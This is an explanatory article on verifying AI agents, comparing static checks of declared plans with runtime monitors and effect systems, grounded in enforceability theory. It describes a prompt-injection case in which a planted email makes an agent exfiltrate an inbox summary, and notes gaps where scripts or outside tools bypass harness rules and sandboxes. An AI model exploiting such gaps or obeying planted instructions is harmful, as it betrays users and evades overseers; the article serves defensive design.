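# Static checking of declared intent versus runtime monitoring of agent actions

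## Checking an agent before it acts and while it acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse, so the people who deploy agents want assurance that a harmful one will not happen. Before the agent starts, a program can examine what the agent has committed to, such as a plan, a piece of code or a list of permissions. While the agent works, a program can examine each action the agent attempts and stop those that break a rule. Software engineers have used both methods for decades. Compilers reject faulty programs before they run, and operating systems refuse forbidden file accesses as they occur. The two kinds of check have access to different information, so each misses certain harms, however well it is designed.

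### The agent loop

An agent's model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

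The model never accesses files or networks directly, so the harness is the natural place for a checkpoint. *How the agent loop works*, from the documentation for Anthropic's agent toolkit, describes hooks, which are pieces of a developer's code that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. When a call is denied, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

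An agent's next action depends on text that nobody had vetted when the task began, because every tool result goes back into the prompt. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool description. The attack works because current models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only process.

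Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), gives the example of an agent with one tool for fetching mail and another for sending it. The user asks for a summary of her inbox. One email, disguised as a compliance notice, contains instructions to send the summary to an outside address and not tell the user. The agent follows them, and the user sees an ordinary summary.

### A four-line plan

Consider a user who asks an agent to summarise a contract and send the summary to Bob, whose address is somewhere in a message that the user has received. The agent might write this plan before doing anything else:

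```
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
address  = ask_model("Find Bob's email address", message)
summary  = ask_model("Summarise this contract", contract)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The two middle lines call a language model that returns an answer and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) analyses a very similar plan, which reads messages from a channel, has a model extract Bob's address and sends him a note about a meeting. The paper extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection in which one model writes the plan from the user's trusted request and a separate model without tools reads the untrusted material. An instruction hidden in the message can therefore change only the value stored in `address`, and cannot add a fifth line to the plan.

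That still leaves plenty of room for harm:

- The email goes to the wrong recipient. The message may mention two people called Bob, or an attacker may have written it and put in an address of their own.
- The summary contains something secret, such as a price that Bob should not know.
- A tool does more than its name suggests. `read_file` might leave a copy of the contract in a temporary folder, an extra file that appears nowhere in the plan.
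- The plan has a condition in it, so that the agent sends the email only if the contract contains a termination clause. Bob can then infer the clause from the arrival of the email, even if the summary omits it. This is an implicit flow, information that travels through which branch a program took and not through a copied value.

The email and the stray copy are both side effects, meaning changes that a computation makes outside itself.

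### What an agent can commit to in advance

Declared intent is any commitment an agent makes before acting that a machine can check. A plan can pass every check even if nothing forces the model that carries out the task to follow it.

Plans in ordinary words do badly on both counts. Codex includes a tool that the model uses to update such a plan, and programming agents often start from written instructions about how to proceed, but they do not always follow them. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of one programming agent with four models and eight variations of the plan. Periodic reminders of the plan could reduce violations, which implies that the plan does not bind the agent by itself.

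A person or another language model must also judge whether the agent kept to such a plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives a model a rubric under which extra actions do not count against the agent unless they replace or prevent a planned step. This is a sensible way to measure whether an agent finishes what it set out to do, but no use for security. An agent could carry out all four lines above, then email the contract to a stranger, and still earn full marks. A plan in words is therefore not declared intent in the strict sense.

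The four lines are a plan written as code, so a program can parse them, list the tools they call and trace which value goes where. Whether the agent has to follow the plan depends on what executes it. In CaMeL, an interpreter runs the code and makes the tool calls, so no model can depart from the plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is less strict by default. It verifies a plan before any tool runs, but a language model then does the work and is free to choose which tool to call next, consulting the plan as a flowchart. A separate monitor catches deviations that break a rule. For high-stakes work, a strict mode permits only the steps that the plan allows at that point.

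Developers can also fix the workflow themselves, as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and its edges are the permitted transitions between them. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI execute these graphs, so the graph constrains the order of steps but not what the model writes at each one. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (*Agentproof*, 2026) extract the graph automatically and test properties such as whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval. They point out that some frameworks allow changes to the graph during execution, after which the earlier result may no longer hold.

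A type signature is the line of code that specifies what a function takes in and returns. Some languages add an effect row, a list of the operations the function may perform on the outside world. *ETAS* (2026) presents a language for agents whose compiler combines such lists across all the functions that call one another and checks them against declared limits. For the contract task, the list would include reading a file, querying a model and sending an email. If it did not include writing a file, the compiler could reject code that explicitly wrote one.

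Permission lists are the form most users encounter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user writes rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require confirmation. The harness enforces these rules, whereas instructions in the prompt can influence only what the model attempts. A permission list can forbid a tool or restrict some of its arguments, but it cannot express that one call must come before another, or that text from the contract must not end up in an email.

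### Soundness, false alarms and complete mediation

A static check examines declared intent before any of it runs, then accepts or rejects it. A runtime monitor receives each action as the agent attempts it and can allow, block or change it. Both compare a rule with a trace, the sequence of events that a monitor can observe in one run.

What counts as an event is a design choice. He and colleagues record each tool call with its arguments and result, whereas Xavier and colleagues define a trace as a path through the graph, without any values. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, show why this choice matters. Suppose the only events are receiving an email and sending one. An agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then replies will satisfy a rule about who gets a reply, because the leak is not recorded as an event. They suggest forbidding everything that the rules do not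 expressly allow. This helps only if the leak passes through the checkpoint.

The central property of a static check is soundness, which means that it never accepts a plan that can break the rules. Let *T* be the set of traces that a plan could produce, and *R* the set of traces that a rule permits. The plan obeys the rule if *T* lies inside *R*. A checker usually cannot compute *T*, because it would have to try every possible contract and every possible reply from the model, so it computes a larger set *A* that contains all of *T*. This is called over-approximation. If *A* lies inside *R*, then so does *T*, and the checker can safely accept the plan.

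The checker raises a false alarm, rejecting a harmless plan, when a trace in *A* breaks the rule but no trace in *T* does. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues' checker assumes that any loop can stop or continue after each round, regardless of the actual number of items. This assumption makes it block some safe plans but does not make it miss any violations.

The contract plan can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the rule is that email may go only to colleagues, and the agent adds a line that halts the plan unless `address` is in the company directory. Every run now obeys the rule, but a checker that tracks only where values came from will still reject the plan, because `address` comes from an outside message.

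A monitor doesn't need a set of possible traces because it checks each tool call when the agent requests it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalises the procedure and traces the idea back to Anderson's 1972 reference monitor. The monitor keeps a state *s* that summarises what has happened so far. When the agent requests a tool call *t*, the monitor pauses execution, computes the resulting state Δ(*s*, *t*), and applies a test that returns either Allow or Block. If the test returns Allow, the tool runs and the new state becomes current. If it returns Block, the monitor discards the new state and sends the agent an explanation, which the agent can use to try to recover. For the email in line four, the test could compare the actual address with the directory.

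All of this requires complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through the check. Widely used agents do not fully meet this condition. Claude Code's rules against reading or editing a file cover its own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but Anthropic warns that they do not cover a Python script that opens files itself, and recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system for that case. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. If `read_file` came from such a server, its stray copy of the contract would bypass the harness entirely. A static check would also miss the copy, because the tool's description does not mention it.

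### The agent as a scattered program

These concepts come from the study of programming languages, and Barke and Murali argue that agents belong in the same field. They describe an agent as a program without a single body of source code, whose behaviour depends on prompts, tool descriptions, memory, policies, plans and the logic that connects them. Parts that look harmless on their own can fail in combination. For example, a prompt may tell an agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can report whether the customer has returned the item. A static check across all the parts can expose that gap before deployment.

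During a run, the monitor they propose keeps a compact record of the facts established so far, their sources, and any open obligations. In their worked example, an agent retrieves an order, checks the return policy and then requests a refund. The request has the right format, but the record shows that the customer has not yet shipped the item, so the monitor blocks the call and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. Facts can also become outdated, so a calendar agent that checked someone's availability early in a conversation should check again before booking the meeting.

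The essay is a research agenda and contains no measurements of how well these checks work. It is most useful where it describes how agents differ from ordinary software. An agent may revise its memory, plans or instructions as it runs, so a check made at the start can become out of date. A rule may depend on a condition that has no definite true-or-false value, as when a cooking agent has to rely on a fallible model to judge whether food is rotten. One run can also produce several different logs. If an agent hands a resource to a sub-agent, the log may record the release of that resource before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. A rule against acquiring the same resource twice without releasing it in between then holds for one log and fails for the other.

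### All runs without values, or one run with them

A static check covers all runs of what the agent declared, including runs that no test has triggered, but it has no access to the values a run will produce. For the contract plan, it can establish that `send_email` is called once, that this call comes last, and that the recipient comes from the message. It cannot establish that the address is Bob's, because the address has not been extracted yet. A monitor has the address at the moment of sending, but it covers only one run, and only the part of that run that has already happened. Formal results show limits on what either method can enforce, even with perfect engineering.

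Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found the same division in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. Static methods assumed a finite workflow fixed in advance, but an agent that plans as it goes has no such workflow. Monitors could handle these agents, but a monitor that judges a single action cannot account for actions the model has not yet generated. No study in the review both covered whole plans and scaled to open-ended ones. The main search ended in May 2026, before *Soteria* and *CaMeLoT* were published, both of which combine static checking with runtime monitoring.

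The two also differ in how much the agent has done by the time a problem is caught. When a static check rejects a plan, no tool has run, so there is nothing to undo. In Meijer's example, a monitor that stops the outgoing email acts after the agent has read the private mail. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent for a security team that must obtain approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan has no approval step, a monitor will detect this only at the end of the investigation, which may be long.

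Commercial products mostly check agents at run time. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) compares ten professional agent platforms and finds that all of them verify at run time except Microsoft's AutoGen, which relies mainly on human approval and sandboxes. The platforms check less before deployment. For OpenAI's Agents SDK, the comparison lists only a check on data format, not behaviour.

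Meijer favours verification before execution but expects some checks to remain at run time, as in Java and .NET. Those platforms verify a program's types before it starts, but they cannot determine in advance which array positions it will access, so they check each access as it happens. A residual monitor is a runtime check for the part of a rule that could not be proved in advance. The *ETAS* compiler keeps one wherever the path through an agent program remains uncertain. In the contract plan, a static check could verify the number of emails and their place in the order, leaving only a runtime check for line four that compares the extracted address with the directory.

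## What each kind of check can enforce in principle

A monitor can stop an email to the wrong Bob because the mistake happens at one identifiable moment in one run. Violations of many other rules that people would want an agent to follow can't be pinned to such a moment. From 2000 onwards, computer scientists worked out which rules a monitor can enforce and which a static check can decide, assuming perfect engineering. They had ordinary programs in mind, so applying their results to agents takes some care, mainly because nobody can usefully analyse the model at the centre of an agent as a program.

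### Rules that a single run can break

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), treats a system as the set of all the runs it could produce, and a security policy as a yes-or-no test on that set. This is broader than a list of permitted traces, because the test may also compare runs with one another. His monitor receives the steps of one run just before they happen, and its only remedy is to stop the system. It has no information about later steps or about runs that did not take place. Any policy that such a monitor enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

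- The policy judges every run on its own. In symbols, a set of runs *T* obeys the policy exactly when *p*(σ) is true for each run σ in *T*, where *p* is a test on single runs.
- If a partial run fails *p*, every continuation of it fails too. The system might halt at any point, so the monitor cannot let a bad partial run continue in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- A run that fails *p* does so within a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would never be a moment at which to stop it.

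Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens, such as emailing a stranger. A liveness property states that something eventually happens, such as a refund for every returned item. No finite run can violate this requirement, because the refund might still come. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything other than delivering once a customer has paid, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

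Two monitors running together enforce both of their safety properties, so a developer can write an agent's rules as many small ones. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the one intended, but it will then block some harmless runs.

### A small security automaton

Schneider's formal model of a monitor is the security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of possible events, and a transition rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. Where the rule gives no next state, the monitor intervenes. For the policy "no email after reading a secret file", which narrows an example of Schneider's, two states are enough:

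| Current state | The agent attempts to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | read a secret file | allow, move to Exposed |
| Clean (start) | do anything else | allow, stay in Clean |
| Exposed | send an email | no next state, so the monitor stops it |
| Exposed | do anything else | allow, stay in Exposed |

Suppose the contract from the four-line plan counts as secret. The first line moves the automaton to Exposed, the two model queries leave it there, and the monitor stops the email in the last line. It would also stop an email that contained nothing from the contract, because the automaton records only that the agent has read the file, not what the email contains. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a rule stricter than the absence of leaks.

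According to Schneider's analysis, a monitor that returns a rejection message, as agent harnesses do, cannot enforce more policies than one that ends the run.

This automaton stores only one fact, which is still more than many agent defences store. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a planted instruction can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary tool calls, but most defences in use apply rules to one call or one prompt at a time. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured the difference memory makes on a calendar assistant built on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the assistant exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 violations. A guard that kept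 a running total left none, and it blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the practical benefit of memory depends on the model.

The automaton also needs complete mediation, and Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A current example is the policy in *Tether* (2026) that forbids an agent from uploading a file it copied from a particular data file and has not rewritten since. The policy can refer to copying and writing directly if the agent has separate tools for them. If the agent has only a general shell tool, each event is a string of commands, and the policy can only approximate the same intent.

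### Missing events and unanswerable questions

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), distinguish two reasons why a check can fail. In their model, a program reads from an input tape, works on a private tape and records observable events on a third. No mechanism can enforce a rule if the events it depends on never appear in that record. Even when they do, a mechanism may lack the computational power to decide whether the program obeys the rule, though a different mechanism might succeed.

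The monitor receives no event when `read_file` leaves a stray copy behind, so fixing this takes a sandbox that reports file writes rather than a more sophisticated monitor. Replacing one checker with another can fix a failed defence only if the events needed to detect the problem are already being reported.

Agents add a difficulty that fits neither description well. A monitor may have the full text of an email and still need to determine whether it contains personal information. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves results about which rules a monitor can enforce when it gets correct answers to such questions, then examines what happens when the answers come from a fallible judge. He gave 23 judge models 132 short instructions, including 35 attack goals. When he calibrated one of them, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10% of the attacks, it blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The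 threshold had to be cautious because there were so few attacks to calibrate on, and a larger sample might give a better trade-off. Still, a rule that relies on such a judge has an error rate even if the automaton enforcing it is sound.

### Decidable and co-recursively enumerable rules

A static check must finish in finite time, so Hamlen and colleagues conclude that the policies it can enforce exactly are the decidable properties of programs. A property is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct answer, yes or no. For example, "this program halts within 100 steps" is decidable, because a checker can simulate the program for 100 steps on every input the program could read in that time. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for all programs whether they eventually halt, which is known as the halting problem.

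The limit for monitors is wider. Every policy they can enforce is co-recursively enumerable, which means that some procedure will detect any violating program in finite time but may run forever on a compliant one. The procedure can search through all of a program's partial runs, starting with the shortest. If the program can break the rule, the search eventually reaches a run that does. Otherwise, the search never ends and never confirms that the program is safe. The co-recursively enumerable properties include all the decidable ones and some undecidable ones.

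The paper's example of the gap is a rule that protects the boot sector, the part of a hard disk that a computer reads when it starts up. The rule is that a program never writes to memory cells 0 to 511, which represent the boot sector.

No static check can decide exactly whether a program will write to the boot sector. If we take any program *X* that leaves the boot sector alone and add a final instruction that writes to cell 0 after *X* finishes, the new program breaks the rule exactly when *X* halts. A checker that was always right about boot-sector writes would therefore solve the halting problem.

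Protecting the boot sector is easier for a monitor, which can block a write to any of the 512 cells just before it happens, without determining in advance whether the program will attempt one. A static check can also protect the boot sector, but only by over-approximation, such as rejecting every program that contains a write whose destination it cannot determine.

### A monitor that can read the program

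Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can enforce any rule that a static check can decide, provided it receives the program's text as its first event. The monitor can then run the same check and stop the program before its first step. It can also enforce some rules that a static check can't decide, as the boot sector example shows.

*Through the Lens of Code Granularity*, by Engram and Ligatti, describes all security mechanisms as runtime mechanisms that differ in how much code they read at a time. On this view, a static analyser intercepts a program at its entry point and reads all of it. Waiting until the program runs can make the analysis more precise. In one example, a Java method opens a file and closes it only if its argument is below ten. A sound static analyser has to consider both cases, so it reports that the file may stay open. A mechanism that reads the method's code when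 the program calls it with the number five can rule out the file staying open and allow the call.

The corollary holds only if both mechanisms have the same information. Hamlen and colleagues note that if a static check receives the source code and a monitor receives compiled code that lacks some information, each may enforce policies that the other cannot.

This condition usually fails for agents. The tool calls come from a language model, and a company that uses a hosted model does not have its weights. Even with the weights, the analysis would yield little, because models normally sample their next piece of text, which leaves a very large range of outputs possible, many of them extremely unlikely. A sound analysis that ignored probabilities would have to treat nearly any tool call the harness accepts as possible, so it would reject nearly every agent that has a dangerous tool. A typical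 agent monitor is therefore much closer to Schneider's original, which has access only to the run so far.

The corollary does apply to the part of an agent that is ordinary code. For example, a monitor inside CaMeL's interpreter could read the whole plan before the first call, which would effectively be a static check. If the agent chooses each action only after seeing the previous result, the monitor has no plan to read.

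### Plans simple enough to decide

The halting problem rules out a perfect checker for arbitrary programs, but an agent's plan need not be an arbitrary program. The contract plan has four lines and no loop, so a checker can list its tool calls in order. Loops make this harder. Nikolaou and colleagues make a simplifying assumption about loops that turns the plan into a finite graph but causes some false alarms. A checker can always decide whether any path through a finite graph breaks a rule about the order of calls.

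A small addition to a policy language can make it impossible to determine in every case whether a policy is enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues studied whether a procedure can determine, from a policy's description, if any monitor could enforce it. Such a procedure exists for policies written as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, although the best known methods can take exponential time. For pushdown automata, which add an unbounded stack, no procedure can give an answer in every case.

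Ray found a similar boundary for rules that use counters. If the rules use two counters that can increase, decrease and be tested for zero, no procedure can determine in general whether they would ever block anything. If counters can only increase and the rules compare them only with fixed limits, the question becomes decidable under a few further restrictions. The restricted language can still express a daily spending cap for each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

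Decidable questions can still take too much computation to answer. Model checking systematically explores a system's possible states, and according to Dantas and colleagues, the number of states explodes on tasks of realistic size.

Another approach is proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Hamlen and colleagues explain that some policies that are undecidable for code alone become decidable for code paired with a proof. Checking that each step of a given proof follows from the last is mechanical, even where finding the proof is not. A plan-writing model could in principle find the proofs, and the checker would not need to trust the model.

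### Changing the program instead of judging it

Hamlen and colleagues describe a policy that no monitor can enforce, but that a simple change to the program can. A directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and untrusted programs can request a list of its contents. The policy requires each program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there.

To enforce this by observation, a monitor would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done on a different input. For arbitrary programs, that is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which is not even co-recursively enumerable. Running a second copy of the program without the file does not solve the problem, because the two copies may behave equivalently overall without matching step by step, and the monitor might have to pause one indefinitely while it waits for the other.

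A program rewriter avoids the comparison by altering the program in advance so that every directory listing omits the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rest can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which kind it was given. Formally, a rewriter is a computable function *R* from programs to programs such that, for every program *M*, *R*(*M*) obeys the policy, and *R*(*M*) is equivalent to *M* if *M* already obeyed it.

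The following table sets out which mechanisms can enforce four policies exactly, that is, with no violations and no false alarms:

| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | no | no | no |

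An agent's harness can use the same method as the rewriter. If it removes the secret file from a tool's result before adding that result to the prompt, the file cannot affect the model's output, and nobody has to analyse the model.

Rewriting can also place a monitor inside the program it watches. A tool inserts checks before each relevant instruction, and these checks form an inlined reference monitor. Schneider describes prototypes for Intel x86 code and the Java virtual machine that inserted a simulation of a security automaton, then analyzed the program to simplify or remove unnecessary checks. The remaining checks form a residual monitor. For agents, this works on plans written as code, where a tool can insert a check before `send_email`, but there is no corresponding place to insert one inside the model.

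### Holding actions back

Schneider's result concerns monitors that can only let an action through or stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), consider a stronger type, the edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. The resulting run must always obey the policy (soundness), and a run that already obeyed the policy must keep its meaning (transparency).

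An edit automaton gets its extra power from being able to suppress a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken place. If the series turns out to be legitimate, the automaton inserts all the actions at once. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

This lets the edit automaton enforce rules that a run breaks temporarily and later satisfies. One example in the paper is a rule that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. A run that has acted but not yet performed the audit violates the rule, but a later audit repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. The automaton enforces it by withholding all of the run's actions until the audit occurs.

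The rules that this method covers are called infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its partial runs obey it, so there is always another point at which the automaton can safely release what it has held. All safety properties qualify, as do some liveness properties. A rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed does not qualify if there are several resources. A program could close each one in turn but always have at least one open, so the automaton would never reach a point where it could safely release what it had held.

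Many of an agent's actions do nothing useful until they reach the outside world, and this limits what a monitor can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues use email as an example. A monitor cannot simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, examine what the program does with it, and only then decide to block the message.

Ray makes this limit precise for tool-using agents. He considers a gate that decides on each call before an irreversible action. If the questions in its rules are answered correctly, the gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can represent. An edit automaton can enforce strictly more. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation came. The gate must either allow the payment, which it cannot take back, or block it, which interferes with a run in which the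 confirmation would have followed.

Developers can recover part of the lost enforcement power by giving agents tools whose effects are easy to postpone. If an agent edits files in a separate copy of a folder, or saves messages as drafts instead of sending them, the harness can release or discard the whole batch. This does not work when the agent needs a call's real result before it can continue.

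### Actions that a monitor can only observe

A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody should wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but it is caused by the passing of time, which a monitor cannot stop. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

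Hamlen and colleagues found a related problem with resources that a service cannot take back. A program signals that it has finished with a resource, the service lends it to another program, and the first program then uses it again. A monitor can detect the forbidden use, but by then both programs have access. The researchers therefore treat co-recursive enumerability as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. They propose that the policies monitors can truly enforce are those within this bound that rewriting can also enforce.

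Basin and colleagues build the distinction into the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or hurry the clock, but it can refuse the login, so it can enforce the rule.
- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time. Here the violation occurs when the clock ticks once too often, and the monitor has nothing to refuse.

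A monitor that responds by stopping the system can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. Every violation must occur at an action the monitor can prevent, there must be a procedure for determining which finite runs are still acceptable, and a run in which nothing has happened yet must obey the policy.

A monitor can only observe many of the events an agent faces, such as the arrival of an email or anything an outside server does after it receives a call. It also cannot enforce a rule that the agent must report a security incident within an hour, because missing the deadline involves no action that the monitor could block. If the rule instead bans purchases while a report is overdue, the monitor can enforce it by refusing them. Rewriting a deadline as a restriction on later actions in this way still does not guarantee that the agent will file the report.

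### Rules about sets of runs

Schneider's first condition excludes most rules about information. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a rule about individual runs, such as "no network writes after reading a file", a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. It specifies which whole systems are acceptable, so whether one run is acceptable may depend on which others are possible. For example, a requirement that the average response time across all runs stay below one second allows a slow run if enough others are fast.

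Noninterference is also a hyperproperty. It requires that changing secret inputs never changes what a public observer sees. The contract plan violates it if the agent emails Bob only when there is a termination clause. Neither the run with the email nor the run without it contains anything objectionable, so the leak is visible only when the two are compared.

Stopping runs can break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If only the runs that output the secret bit remain, the system reveals it every time. A monitor that blocks some runs could in principle create a leak this way.

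Pandey and colleagues apply the theory to agents through a scheduling assistant. The user allows it to reveal when she is free or busy, but not why. For any two runs *a* and *b*, their rule has the form

low(*a*) = low(*b*) and *D*(hi(*a*)) = *D*(hi(*b*)) ⇒ α(obs(*a*)) = α(obs(*b*)).

Here low is the request and other non-sensitive input, hi is the private calendar, and *D* keeps only the calendar's free and busy times. What the assistant discloses is obs, and α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter, such as the slots offered. Two runs with the same request and the same free times must therefore offer the same slots.

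No monitor can detect violations of this rule from single runs without raising false alarms. Any run compared with itself satisfies the formula, so each run on its own is compliant, and a monitor that never flags a compliant run can never flag anything. This holds however capable the monitor is and whatever information it has about the run.

A further test of the rule used nine language models as judges. In the test case, a busy slot was an ordinary meeting in one run and a confidential interview in the other, and the assistant offered a different free slot in each. When the judges approved or blocked one action at a time, eight never blocked the leaking case in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it three times, compared with once for a harmless control. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.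 The failure on single actions was inevitable because nothing in those actions reveals the leak. Llama-4-Maverick's result is more informative because it shows that a judge can have both runs and still miss the difference.

None of the six agent defences in the survey, which include CaMeL, compares runs in this way. This finding is based on the published designs, not on tests of the software. A designer who wants to detect such leaks therefore has two options. One is to accept false alarms from a monitor, for example one that blocks every reply once the assistant has read why the user is busy. The other is to compare runs, either during operation or in an audit afterwards.

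Comparing a finite number of runs gives only statistical evidence when a model samples its output, because the slots it offers may differ by chance. An audit of 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak, which puts the true rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. The first analysis had reported a leak, but in the raw outputs the offered slots were identical and only the wording differed.

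Static checks can consider more than one possible run, so they can address rules that compare runs before the agent acts. In the contract plan, a checker can establish that the email depends on a condition that tests the contract. It cannot analyse what happens inside a call to a model, so it has to assume that the answer depends on everything in the prompt. Monitors that track labels on values make similar approximations, and a separate impossibility result applies to them if those labels can change during a run.

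The harness can prevent the leak without detecting it by giving the model only the free and busy times. The slots the model offers then cannot depend on the reasons for the busy times. The assistant also can't use those reasons to help the user, for example by avoiding the hour after a difficult interview. If the plan is code, a static check can verify before the first call that the reasons never enter the prompt.

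## Declaring side effects in advance with effect systems

An effect system adds effect rows to a language's types. These list what a piece of code may do to the outside world, and the compiler checks them before anything runs. Lucassen's MIT doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), proposed that every expression in a program should have both a type and an effect. Lucassen and his supervisor, David Gifford, presented the approach at a programming-languages conference the following year in *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988).

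Lucassen wanted compilers to find parts of a program that could safely run at the same time. Two expressions interfere if one may write to memory that the other reads or writes, so the compiler needs to know which memory each may use. Existing analyses worked this out from a map of which function calls which, but no compiler can always draw that map exactly in a language where programs can store functions in variables and pass them around. Lucassen instead recorded a function's effects in its type, which goes wherever the function goes. Agent frameworks have a similar problem. They keep tools in registries that can change during a run, so, as *ETAS* points out, a caller cannot tell from a workflow's ordinary types what the workflow may do.

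In *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects*, Gordon (2017) describes Java's checked exceptions as the best-known effect system. A Java method lists the errors it may raise, and any method that calls it must handle them or list them too. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller knew of no other effect system in a widely used industrial language, and thought the main obstacle was how many annotations programmers had to write. That matters less when a model writes the plan, although a person reviewing it still has to read the annotations.

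### Combining effects across calls

A compiler with an effect system derives statements of the form

Γ ⊢ *e* : τ ! ε.

Γ lists the variables in scope with their types, *e* is an expression, τ is the type of its result, and ε is its effect row, treated as a set. In the standard rules, which Gordon sets out, a compound expression has the effects of all its parts.

Functions need a separate rule, because defining a function does nothing to the outside world. Its type, τ₁ → τ₂ ! ε, records the effects of its body, and these count only when something calls it. Suppose *f* has this type, working out which function *f* refers to has effects ε₁, and computing its argument *a* has effects ε₂. The call then has all three sets of effects:

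Γ ⊢ *f*(*a*) : τ₂ ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε.

For the contract plan, the compiler goes through the lines in order:

| Line | Result | Operation | Row so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contract = read_file(...)` | text | File.read | File.read |
| `address = ask_model(...)` | text | Model.query | File.read, Model.query |
| `summary = ask_model(...)` | text | Model.query | File.read, Model.query |
| `send_email(...)` | nothing | Email.send | File.read, Model.query, Email.send |

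The third line leaves the row unchanged because a row is a set and already contains Model.query. If the developer has declared that this agent may only read files and query a model, the compiler finds Email.send in the final row and rejects the plan before any tool opens the contract. Moving the last line into a helper function would not hide Email.send, because the rule for calls adds the helper's effects to the caller's row.

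Lucassen decided that effects should not depend on values known only at run time. A conditional therefore has the effects of its test and of both branches, even though only one branch will run. Because of this over-approximation, a plan that might send an email has the same effect row as one that always does.

When a model chooses its tools as it runs, the compiler has no fixed sequence of calls to check. It can still compute an upper bound on the agent's effects by combining the effects of every tool on the agent's list, provided the harness refuses calls to any others. This bound is useful if the agent has a few narrow tools, but it rules out almost nothing if the agent has a general shell tool.

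### Dry runs and other handlers

*An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (Bauer and Pretnar, 2013) describes Eff, a language in which code called an effect handler determines what an operation does. When a program reaches an operation, it pauses, and the handler receives the operation's arguments along with the rest of the program packaged as a function. The handler can supply a result and let the program continue, or abandon the rest.

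A handler can turn the contract plan into a dry run:

```
preview = handler {
    send_email(to, body) => { print(to, body); resume }
}
```

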